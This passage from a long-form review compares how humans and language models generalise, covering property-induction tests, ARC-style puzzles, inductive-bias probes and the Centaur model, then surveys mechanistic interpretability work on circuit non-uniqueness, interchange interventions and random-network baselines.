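Researchers usually give a person and a language model the same few examples and compare their conclusions, because they can't compare the internal parts of the two as they can with two networks. If the conclusions agree, the person and the model may share an inductive bias. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so the agreement may also come from imitation.

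### Robins and sparrows

Someone who learns that robins have sesamoid bones will probably expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this property induction. They ask about obscure or made-up properties so that people have to rely on what they know about the animals. In 1990 Daniel Osherson and colleagues described 13 patterns in such judgements. For example, people treat a fact about robins as better evidence about birds in general than the same fact about penguins.

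Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 of these patterns. In the first experiment, 110 people read pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles and chose the stronger one in each pair. The models did the same for all 792 pairs. GPT-3.5 did badly, often because its answer depended on which argument came first. GPT-4, like people, favoured arguments that generalised between similar things, used typical examples as evidence, or drew narrower conclusions.

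GPT-4's clearest failure was on arguments that become weaker when an example is added. People tend to find "flies have this property, so bees have it" more convincing than "flies and orangutans have this property, so bees have it". They preferred the shorter kind of argument in two of the three domains, while GPT-4 preferred the longer kind in all three.

Osherson's team had a formula that explains the human preference. In the version that Han and colleagues used, the strength of an argument is the average of two numbers. One is the similarity between the conclusion and the closest example. The other is how well the examples cover the smallest category that includes everything in the argument. Suppose flies have a similarity of 0.8 to bees and an average similarity of 0.7 to insects in general. The argument from flies to bees then has a strength of 0.75. Adding orangutans as a second example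 doesn't change the 0.8, but the smallest category is now all animals. If the average animal has a similarity of only 0.4 to the closer of the two examples, the strength falls to 0.6.

Han and colleagues mention another explanation, that people assume whoever chose the examples was trying to help. A helpful person who wanted to show that bees have a property wouldn't bring up orangutans. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 often counted an extra example as extra support, wherever it came from.

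In the second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted their ratings nearly as well as the formula, even though the formula used similarity ratings from people. GPT-4 did worse when the conclusion was about a whole category. For arguments from one mammal to all mammals, its ratings did not correlate with people's.

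The strongest hint of imitation is in the results on diverse evidence. Osherson's team had reported that people find a hippo and a hamster better evidence about all mammals than a hippo and a rhino. Han and colleagues' participants showed no such preference, and for vehicles they leaned the other way. But GPT-4 did prefer diverse evidence about mammals and birds in general, so its answers matched the psychology literature better than they matched the people in the experiment. Han and colleagues note that its training text probably included Osherson's paper. Still, diverse evidence usually is better, so GPT-4 may have reasoned more carefully than people who were rating dozens of arguments for a small payment.

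Both models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models and new participants. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four small open models without collecting new human data. They asked the models questions such as whether robins are "daxable" if birds are. Between 79% and 90% of the answers followed category membership, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar, even if they belonged to different categories. In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman found a comparable effect in people, who were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than to penguins, though they agreed that both are birds.

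### Invented animals and invented words

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made sure that the models had not read the answers. They invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, in which closer relatives shared more properties. They then mixed sentences about these things into the ordinary training text of models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. One property appeared with only one member of a closely related pair, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". For the other member, "ruper", the trained models assigned this property a higher probability than properties of more distant relatives. When the team removed the shared properties that defined the tree, the difference disappeared.

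Nobody had written about bisders, so the models can't have copied this inference. But models already trained on more ordinary text learned to make it more strongly, so human writing seems to have helped. The effect was weaker in larger models given the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts faster and so gain less from grouping them. Larger models seem to generalise less, at least from a small amount of new data, which counts against the argument that larger networks converge because they are more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

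The team didn't teach the same facts to people, but another study did compare people with a language model. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes how researchers asked people and GPT-J to turn made-up adjectives into nouns. English does this in several ways, as in "selfishness" and "sensitivity", so "cormasive" could become "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". Like people, GPT-J seemed to choose by analogy with words it had seen rather than by applying a rule. But people draw on the variety of words they know, more or less regardless of how common each one is, whereas GPT-J was sensitive to how often individual words had appeared in its training text.

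Similar results are harder to interpret when we are unsure how people reason. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) used a task in which, according to The Debrief, people see objects of various colours, sizes and shapes and guess which ones belong to a new category, such as "wudsy" things. Over four experiments, language models fitted people's answers at least as well as the best existing theory, in which people test rules written in a kind of mental logic and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. But the language models and the Bayesian theory predicted different rules. People could be reasoning as the theory describes, as the models do, or in some other way that produces similar answers.

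### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Asking for the rule as well as the answer can help show whether people and models generalise alike. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked for both in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet intended the puzzles to require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space, so that people and machines would start with similar knowledge.

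Beger and colleagues used a simpler set called ConceptARC, with 30 puzzles for each of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, three models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. They compared the models with people using data from an earlier online study. They sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit them.

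The table gives the results for models that received the grids as numbers and could run computer code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the correct rule was to output the colour in the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to output the second smallest of the values that appeared least often. With the colours coded as 2, 5 and 8, in that order, both rules give 5. If the first two colours swap places, the correct answer becomes 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. A person looking at the picture would be very unlikely to think of Claude's rule, because the colours have no numbers on them.

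The main weakness of the comparison is that people saw pictures, while the models in the table received numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work with numbers, which nobody has tested. The human data are also incomplete, because the earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers and the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for right ones. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be smaller than the one in the table.

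The models may not have used the rules they stated. The output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked. But a match on a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the rule, since Claude's description of carrying the 1 also fitted its correct answer to 36 + 59. The evidence is stronger when a model states an odd rule and then produces the particular wrong grid the rule implies. A model may also have no settled rule for a given puzzle. When the team ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the cases it could compare.

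When the models received pictures instead, accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3 and less than 7% for the others, even with computer code to help. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it sometimes found the right rule and then failed to draw the grid correctly. Accuracy alone overstates how often the models reasoned as intended with numbers and understates it with pictures.

Newer models score much higher on such puzzles. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC. Human test-takers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The score counts correct grids, however the solver found them, so it can't establish that Astra uses the rules people use. Astra's errors differ from those of a typical person, who fails many puzzles that Astra solves. This doesn't necessarily mean that they use different rules, because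 a person can find the right rule and then colour a square wrongly. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) argues that a model of human reasoning has to reproduce people's biases and mistakes as well as their accuracy, but Astra makes few mistakes to compare with theirs.

Changing the number codes for the colours would tell us more about how models solve these puzzles than a higher score would. The puzzle is the same whether red is coded as 2 or 7, so a solver that uses the intended rule should do equally well. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues found signs that models have become tuned to the standard codes in both ARC and ARC-AGI-2. They haven't tested the latest models, which may have overcome this.

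### Planets without gravity

Stated rules are useful only if the model reports them accurately. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid the problem with an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model extrapolates from small amounts of new data. It has three steps:

1. **Choose a candidate.** Decide what the model might have learned to keep track of, such as a position.
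2. **Invent small datasets.** Make many of them, all consistent with the candidate but otherwise arbitrary.
3. **Compare the extrapolations.** Train a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, and check whether its predictions for new inputs depend on the candidate.

In one test, the inputs described someone moving along a line of five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end one step from the start. The team gave each position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained the model on 100 labelled sequences. A model biased towards positions should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and should also distinguish between different places. The team scored both behaviours from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

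Before the probe, a Transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, had both learned to predict a legal next step every time. But they generalised quite differently from the same new data. The Transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Models that had learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello also did poorly. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A model then trained to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves exactly right, so it had kept what it needed for its original task but lost much of the other information about the board.

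In the most striking test, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it could predict orbits almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they used a program to search for formulas that fit the model's force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and none resembled Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

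An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the model couldn't have worked out the full answer from orbits alone. The team therefore included the true force at two points of every test orbit in the training data, which left the model to work out only how force changes with distance. A simpler method that received the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law. The five strange formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program that searches for formulas will always return something, and the five could be bad summaries of one complicated pattern. The poor predictions alone show that the model didn't extrapolate by Newton's law.

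These results don't show that people would have done better. Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately without a law of gravity, which Newton later found. The probe is useful for comparing people with models because both could take it. A psychologist could teach people the same sequences of moves and the same arbitrary labels, then check whether people group new sequences by position. Without that comparison, the results show only that a model can make excellent predictions without having the inductive bias its success suggests.

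### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, took the opposite approach and trained a model, also called Centaur, directly to predict what people do. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written records of psychology experiments. These records covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, according to Pirolli (2025) in *Not Even Wrong*. Nature published the work in 2025.

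Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialised theories that psychologists had built for individual tasks. It also predicted choices well when the team changed a task's cover story or structure, and in some kinds of task missing from its training. According to Pirolli, the team claimed in the original preprint that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition, but tempered the claim on publication.

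Critics have tested Centaur in several ways. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test, in which it recalled as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer, but Centaur often continued to predict what people had chosen in the original experiment. In the original tests, Centaur had predicted each choice from the person's real earlier choices. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had it continue from its own choices instead, its behaviour drifted away from people's.

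The memory test is more damaging to Centaur than the others. Centaur was trained to predict what people chose, so when it ignored a strange instruction, it may only have been doing what it was trained to do. A person's earlier choices can also be enough to predict the next one, for instance if they nearly always press the left button. In the memory test, however, presumably no participant had ever faced a list of 256 digits, so Centaur's training data contained no human failures on such lists. A system with human-like memory would have failed without having seen people fail. Centaur seems to have learned where people fail in the experiments it was trained on, but not the limits that cause those failures.

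The team's best defence is Centaur's success on altered tasks, where memorised answers wouldn't help much. But predicting behaviour well on those tasks doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Pirolli calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether its results come from cognitive modelling or from learning the peculiarities of the dataset. Anderson's mimicry argument also applies, since a system can match every human choice while using different representations and processes. Centaur is also an unusual source of evidence for a shared bias, because its developers trained it on the behaviour they wanted it to match. Llama's agreement with people before that training is more relevant, and it was much weaker.

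### Errors that follow the probability of the text

If a model's answers come from imitating text, its errors should reflect what is common in text. Tom McCoy, who led the study of the 100 BERT copies, looked for evidence of this with Shunyu Yao and others in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They found GPT-4's letter-counting errors in this study, which also included a task using a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu".

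Decoding a message takes the same steps whatever the message means. But GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. In a follow-up the next year, OpenAI's o1 was right about 92% of the time on the most likely sentences and 47% on the least likely. Current models may have improved further.

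McCoy and colleagues argue that we should understand a system by asking what problem shaped it, which for a language model is predicting text. Bayes' rule is a good explanation for why a model that decodes unreliably gets likely sentences right more often than unlikely ones. When the model can't decode a letter with certainty, it does best to favour the message that was more probable to begin with.

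People also rely on their expectations. They overlook misprints in familiar phrases and accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Since probability influences both people and models, the size of the effect and the kind of probability are more useful for telling them apart. GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters seemed to depend heavily on how common the answer was in text, which would hardly affect a person who knows how to count. On that task, at least, the model wasn't using the procedure people use.

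### How to tell a shared bias from imitation

A model could agree with people about robins and sparrows for three different reasons. It could have copied the conclusion from its training text. It could have learned from the text how people draw such conclusions, and then drawn this one itself. Or its design and learning rule could give it a bias similar to people's even without human-written training data. Only the third would support the claim that any successful learner generalises as people do. The second would still give the trained model a human-like inductive bias, which is enough to make its behaviour on new problems resemble theirs.

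Testing models on invented material can rule out copying from their training data. Millière and Buckner discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast database. Language models don't work this way, since they produce text that is absent from their training data, but they may still succeed mainly on problems that resemble ones they have seen. A problem about bisders has never appeared anywhere, and neither has "cormasive", so a model that treats them as people do must have generalised. The problem also has to allow more than one reasonable answer, as 1, 2, 4 does. Otherwise, people and models may agree just because both are right.

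Finding out whether a bias came from human writing is harder, because researchers have to change the training data. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on sentences where the subject stood next to its verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. The training data had no such sentences, so the models can't have learned this by copying them. But the training text was still English, and other features of it may have pointed to the right rule.

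A stricter test would use training data that nobody wrote, such as Vafa and colleagues' orbits. Suppose researchers trained one model on human text and another of the same design on simulated worlds, then taught both models and a group of people the same invented facts. If only the model trained on text generalised like the people, its bias probably came from human writing. If both did, the cause would have to be something the models and the people share, such as their learning rules or the structure of the facts. Researchers could test whether the structure of the facts is responsible by changing the facts so that they no longer fit people's usual way of grouping things. A learner that only follows the structure of its data would adopt the new grouping at once, while one with a human-like bias should take about as long as people do.

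## Does looking inside a network settle which algorithm it runs?

An engineer who opened one of Moore's sealed machines could count its states, but a neural network's algorithm is harder to find. A researcher can read every weight, and the activity of every neuron for any input, but these are only numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from them which algorithm the network runs. An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each of its steps happens.

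Méloux and colleagues describe two strategies for identifying the algorithm a network runs. In one, researchers first look for a circuit, a small part of the network that still produces the behaviour when they remove the rest, and then work out what each neuron in it does. The circuit passes if it gives the same output as the full network for every input. The interpretation passes if it is consistent, meaning that researchers get the same result whether they translate the neurons' states into the algorithm's variables and then run a step of the algorithm, or let the network run the step and then translate.

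Some researchers start by guessing an algorithm the network might use for the task, then search for neurons whose activity could represent the algorithm's variables. They test the match by checking for causal alignment, which means that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons in the network.

### Swapping states in an XOR network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a simple test case. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One method is "at least one but not both", which checks whether either input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another is "one without the other", which checks for A without B and for B without A, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods give the right output for all four possible inputs, so we can't distinguish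 them by behaviour.

A network might have two middle neurons and an output neuron, each either on or off. The left neuron is on when at least one input is 1, and the right neuron is on when both inputs are 1. The output neuron is on when the left neuron is on and the right one is off.

To test what the left neuron stands for, a researcher can use an interchange intervention. She runs the network on one input, called the source, and records the neuron's state. She then runs the network on a different input, called the base, but replaces the neuron's state with the recorded one. Suppose the source is 1, 1 and the base is 0, 0. The left neuron is on for the source, so the researcher turns it on during the base run. The right neuron stays off, and the network outputs 1. This matches the algorithm "at least one but not both", because "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false. If the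 left neuron had stood for "A without B", the output should have stayed at 0, because "A without B" is false for both inputs. The swap therefore rules out the "A without B" reading, which fitted the network's output on every ordinary input.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Four possible sources and four possible bases make sixteen swaps for each neuron. In this network, the algorithm "at least one but not both" matches the network's output after every swap.

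### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check almost every possible explanation of how each one worked. One network had two middle layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. It contained 85 circuits that each still computed XOR without error when the team removed the rest of the network. The team then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, which are simple yes-or-no operations such as AND and OR. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. The team also started with candidate algorithms and looked for matches in the network. They tried only two, and both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 different ways altogether, not counting narrower versions of the same match.

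Looking inside can settle more than these figures suggest. The appendix lists the explanations for another XOR network, and they differ less than the totals imply. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, only four aligned with this network, and all four amount to "at least one but not both". Two use the same neurons and differ only in how they label the states. One describes the neurons as checking for "not both" and "at least one", the other as checking for "both" and "neither". The other two check twice whether at least one input is 1. None of the four checks for "one without the other". Looking inside therefore narrowed down the network's method, but left some doubt about which of two neurons stands for "at least one".

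Some of the circuit interpretations also differ only in cases that never arise. One circuit in this network had 24 interpretations. In one, the output neuron is on whenever a certain neuron in the previous layer is off. In another, it is on only when that neuron is off and its neighbour is on. The two interpretations disagree only when both neurons are off, and no input puts the network in that state. This is the same problem as in the 1, 2, 4 puzzle. A researcher could force both neurons off, but the result would show what the weights do in a situation that never occurs, which has little to do with how the network computes XOR.

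Tests that swap states are much stricter than consistency tests. The study's standard small networks averaged about 107,000 circuit interpretations each, but only 2.7 aligned algorithms, in about ten arrangements. Even so, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid arrangement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the team widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of arrangements from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the team found no explanation, and the circuit counts are too low because the team didn't have time to check the larger circuits. The number of explanations fell as the team trained networks to compute more gates at once, but only up to four gates. Longer training made little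 difference. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but gave each one about seven times as many interpretations.

These are toy networks, and language models have a different design and do far more. A network that only has to compute XOR may have so much spare capacity that almost any explanation of how it works would fit. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

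### Redundancy in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs.

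Yavuz used three smaller language models and questions that take two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had shown on a one-step question, whose answer in this example is France. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

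Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preference of one model, seven for another and eight for the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference alone. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13). But Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs an independent test.

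If two separate groups of neurons can each do the same job, there may be no answer to which one is the real circuit, just as neither engine is the real one in an aeroplane that can fly on either. A complete explanation would mention both groups. This redundancy is a property of the network, unlike underdetermination, where the researcher can't tell which of two incompatible explanations is right.

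*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect redundancy in language models. It treats the score of an answer as roughly the sum of many small contributions, one from each connection. Suppose 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the score. They have over a million subsets, but every total lies between 0 and 20, so on average more than 500 subsets fall within each interval of 0.01. Many quite different subsets must therefore give almost the same score, and if the right answer leads by a large enough margin, they also give the same answer.

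The search method also affects which circuit researchers find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes corrupting one part of a working network from restoring one part of a corrupted network. When either of two parts can produce a behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. When the behaviour needs both parts, corrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who uses only one of these methods will therefore miss parts of some circuits. A model's circuit can also change during training. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a language model whose smallest circuit for a task went from two components to three and back to two during the second half of training.

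Two circuits that look different may still do the same thing. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the statistics of the inputs but not the task, and found different circuits that carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* instead varied seven choices researchers make in their analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether one circuit can replace the other.

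*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when small networks trained on logical tasks have a single circuit. Training methods that encourage a network to use few of its parts made a unique circuit only slightly more likely. Wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had found, and so did simpler tasks. The result for tasks fits the contravariance principle, that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. Language models are enormous, which should increase the number of equivalent circuits, but they also do very hard tasks, which should reduce it. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

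### Finding any algorithm in any network

In the XOR example, each of the algorithm's variables matched one neuron. In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map. This is a reversible translation of a layer's activity into a set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. To swap a variable, researchers translate the base and source states, copy the variable's numbers from the source to the base, and translate the result back. They usually find the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until as many swaps as possible have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

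The danger is that the map may do the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The theorem has four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
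- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The team considers these assumptions reasonable for modern networks, though some can fail.

The theorem is not very surprising. If a layer's state still identifies the input, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the base and the source, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select a state that makes the rest of the network produce that output. The algorithm is then in the map rather than the network, so a researcher could conclude that a network carries digits when it actually adds by estimating.

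Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to judge whether the first two groups matched each other if and only if the last two did. The team looked for the variables for the two comparisons using linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, and more flexible non-linear maps. With linear maps, the variables were easy to find in the early layers and harder in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

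In another task, language models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. After training, flexible maps also aligned it with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with the larger ones. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

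However, the flexible maps failed on names that were absent from the data used to fit them. They also failed to match an algorithm that starts by copying one group of numbers, although the theorem suggests that some map could. So the theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can find one that works on new data. Testing every map on new kinds of input is an obvious safeguard, and it is surprising that interpretability researchers don't always do it.

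Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Linearity is therefore a sensible working assumption, but nobody has shown that it always holds. *Parasite Features* (2026) also describes linear maps that mislead researchers by connecting unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable they are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The strictest maps avoided this problem but missed more complicated representations.

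### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested so many points in the brain that some were bound to appear responsive by chance, and they wanted to show that researchers should correct for this.

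*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many results about neural networks have similar problems. In its simplest example, a copy of BERT with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measures of the network's activity were correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier had some success predicting this from the activity, even though the network had learned nothing. The correlations would probably disappear after the correction that the salmon study recommended. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, presumably because even a random network responds to "wonderful" and "terrible" with different patterns of activity, and a classifier can learn which pattern goes with which word.

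The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights, and to take a finding seriously only if the trained network's result clearly exceeds the random one's. Similar comparisons with untrained networks complicated the evidence for shared representations. Researchers can also compare a network with partly trained versions of itself, or with a version that has only one block of layers randomised.

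Random baselines would have revealed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which did perfectly even on untrained language models, but they can miss other problems. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activity with that from other questions about capitals changed nothing, because it was nearly the same for every question. The model relied on this nearly constant activity, but it doesn't explain why the model answered "Paris" rather than another capital.

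Comparing explanations with a baseline also doesn't show which one is right when several pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such errors a low bar and considers the lack of unique explanations the deeper problem. Networks with random weights can also have something to find. Méloux and colleagues found untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and these had several valid explanations too.

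### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts it. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum by the difference between its kinetic and potential energy (the Lagrangian) or by their sum (the Hamiltonian). Both give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. When critics objected that a popular method can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, its defenders similarly replied, in part, that its explanations still predict and control behaviour.

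This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, as long as the explanation also works on new prompts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether people and models use the same algorithm. Even if "it carries digits" and "it estimates" predicted a network's sums equally well, only the first explanation would mean that the network adds like a schoolchild.

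Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave just one candidate for their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. The simplest explanation also need not be the true one, as with Moore's machines.

A better response is to say exactly what the evidence establishes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into three levels and give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

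| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activity predicts whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the model uses this activity |
| Changing the activity makes the model refuse more often | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | Whether this is the mechanism of refusal, and whether the change works against new tricks |
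| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work for other requests |

They ask researchers to state which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they have in mind, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, so whether an observer can distinguish them depends on whether she can test them with a magnet.

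Few researchers state their assumptions so openly. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers that made causal claims and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause. Two people checked 30 papers and found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on how they classified the papers.

Using this approach on the XOR network with four surviving formulas, a researcher can't say which formula the network uses, but she can say that it computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, in one of a few arrangements. This distinguishes it from a network that computes whether one input is on without the other. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms showed that claims about a shared algorithm need this kind of precision.

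In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a similar demand of claims about representations. A network's internals can often change without changing what the network does. In a Transformer, attention depends on multiplying sets of numbers called queries by others called keys. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the products the same, and more complicated changes can preserve the products while altering the angles between queries. A researcher who finds that two queries point in nearly the same direction may therefore have learned only about how this model is written down, and nothing about its computation.

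Yao and colleagues want researchers to state which changes count as mere redescription. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a group. Let φ be the representation, g any change in the group, F the procedure that extracts some object m from the representation, and P the property that the researcher claims m has. The claim makes sense only if

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ)

P(g·m) = P(m)

When the representation is redescribed, the extracted object must change in the corresponding way, and the truth of the claim must not change. The group of redescriptions must also include every internal change that the network's design allows without affecting its output. These rules prevent researchers from treating two descriptions of one network as rival discoveries, or from comparing two networks by a quantity that isn't a property of either, but they don't identify the right explanation.

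### Comparing two models without naming their algorithm

Someone who wants to know whether two systems share an algorithm may not need to know what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test has three steps:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts that lie outside its circuit for the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
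2. For each model, check whether its representations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model.
3. Repeat with new variants. If the two models share an algorithm, each result should occur about half the time.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, one for each model in each round. Congruity is 1 if the models are closer to their own variants in 10 of the 20 comparisons, 0.5 if they are closer in 15, and 0 if they are closer in all 20.

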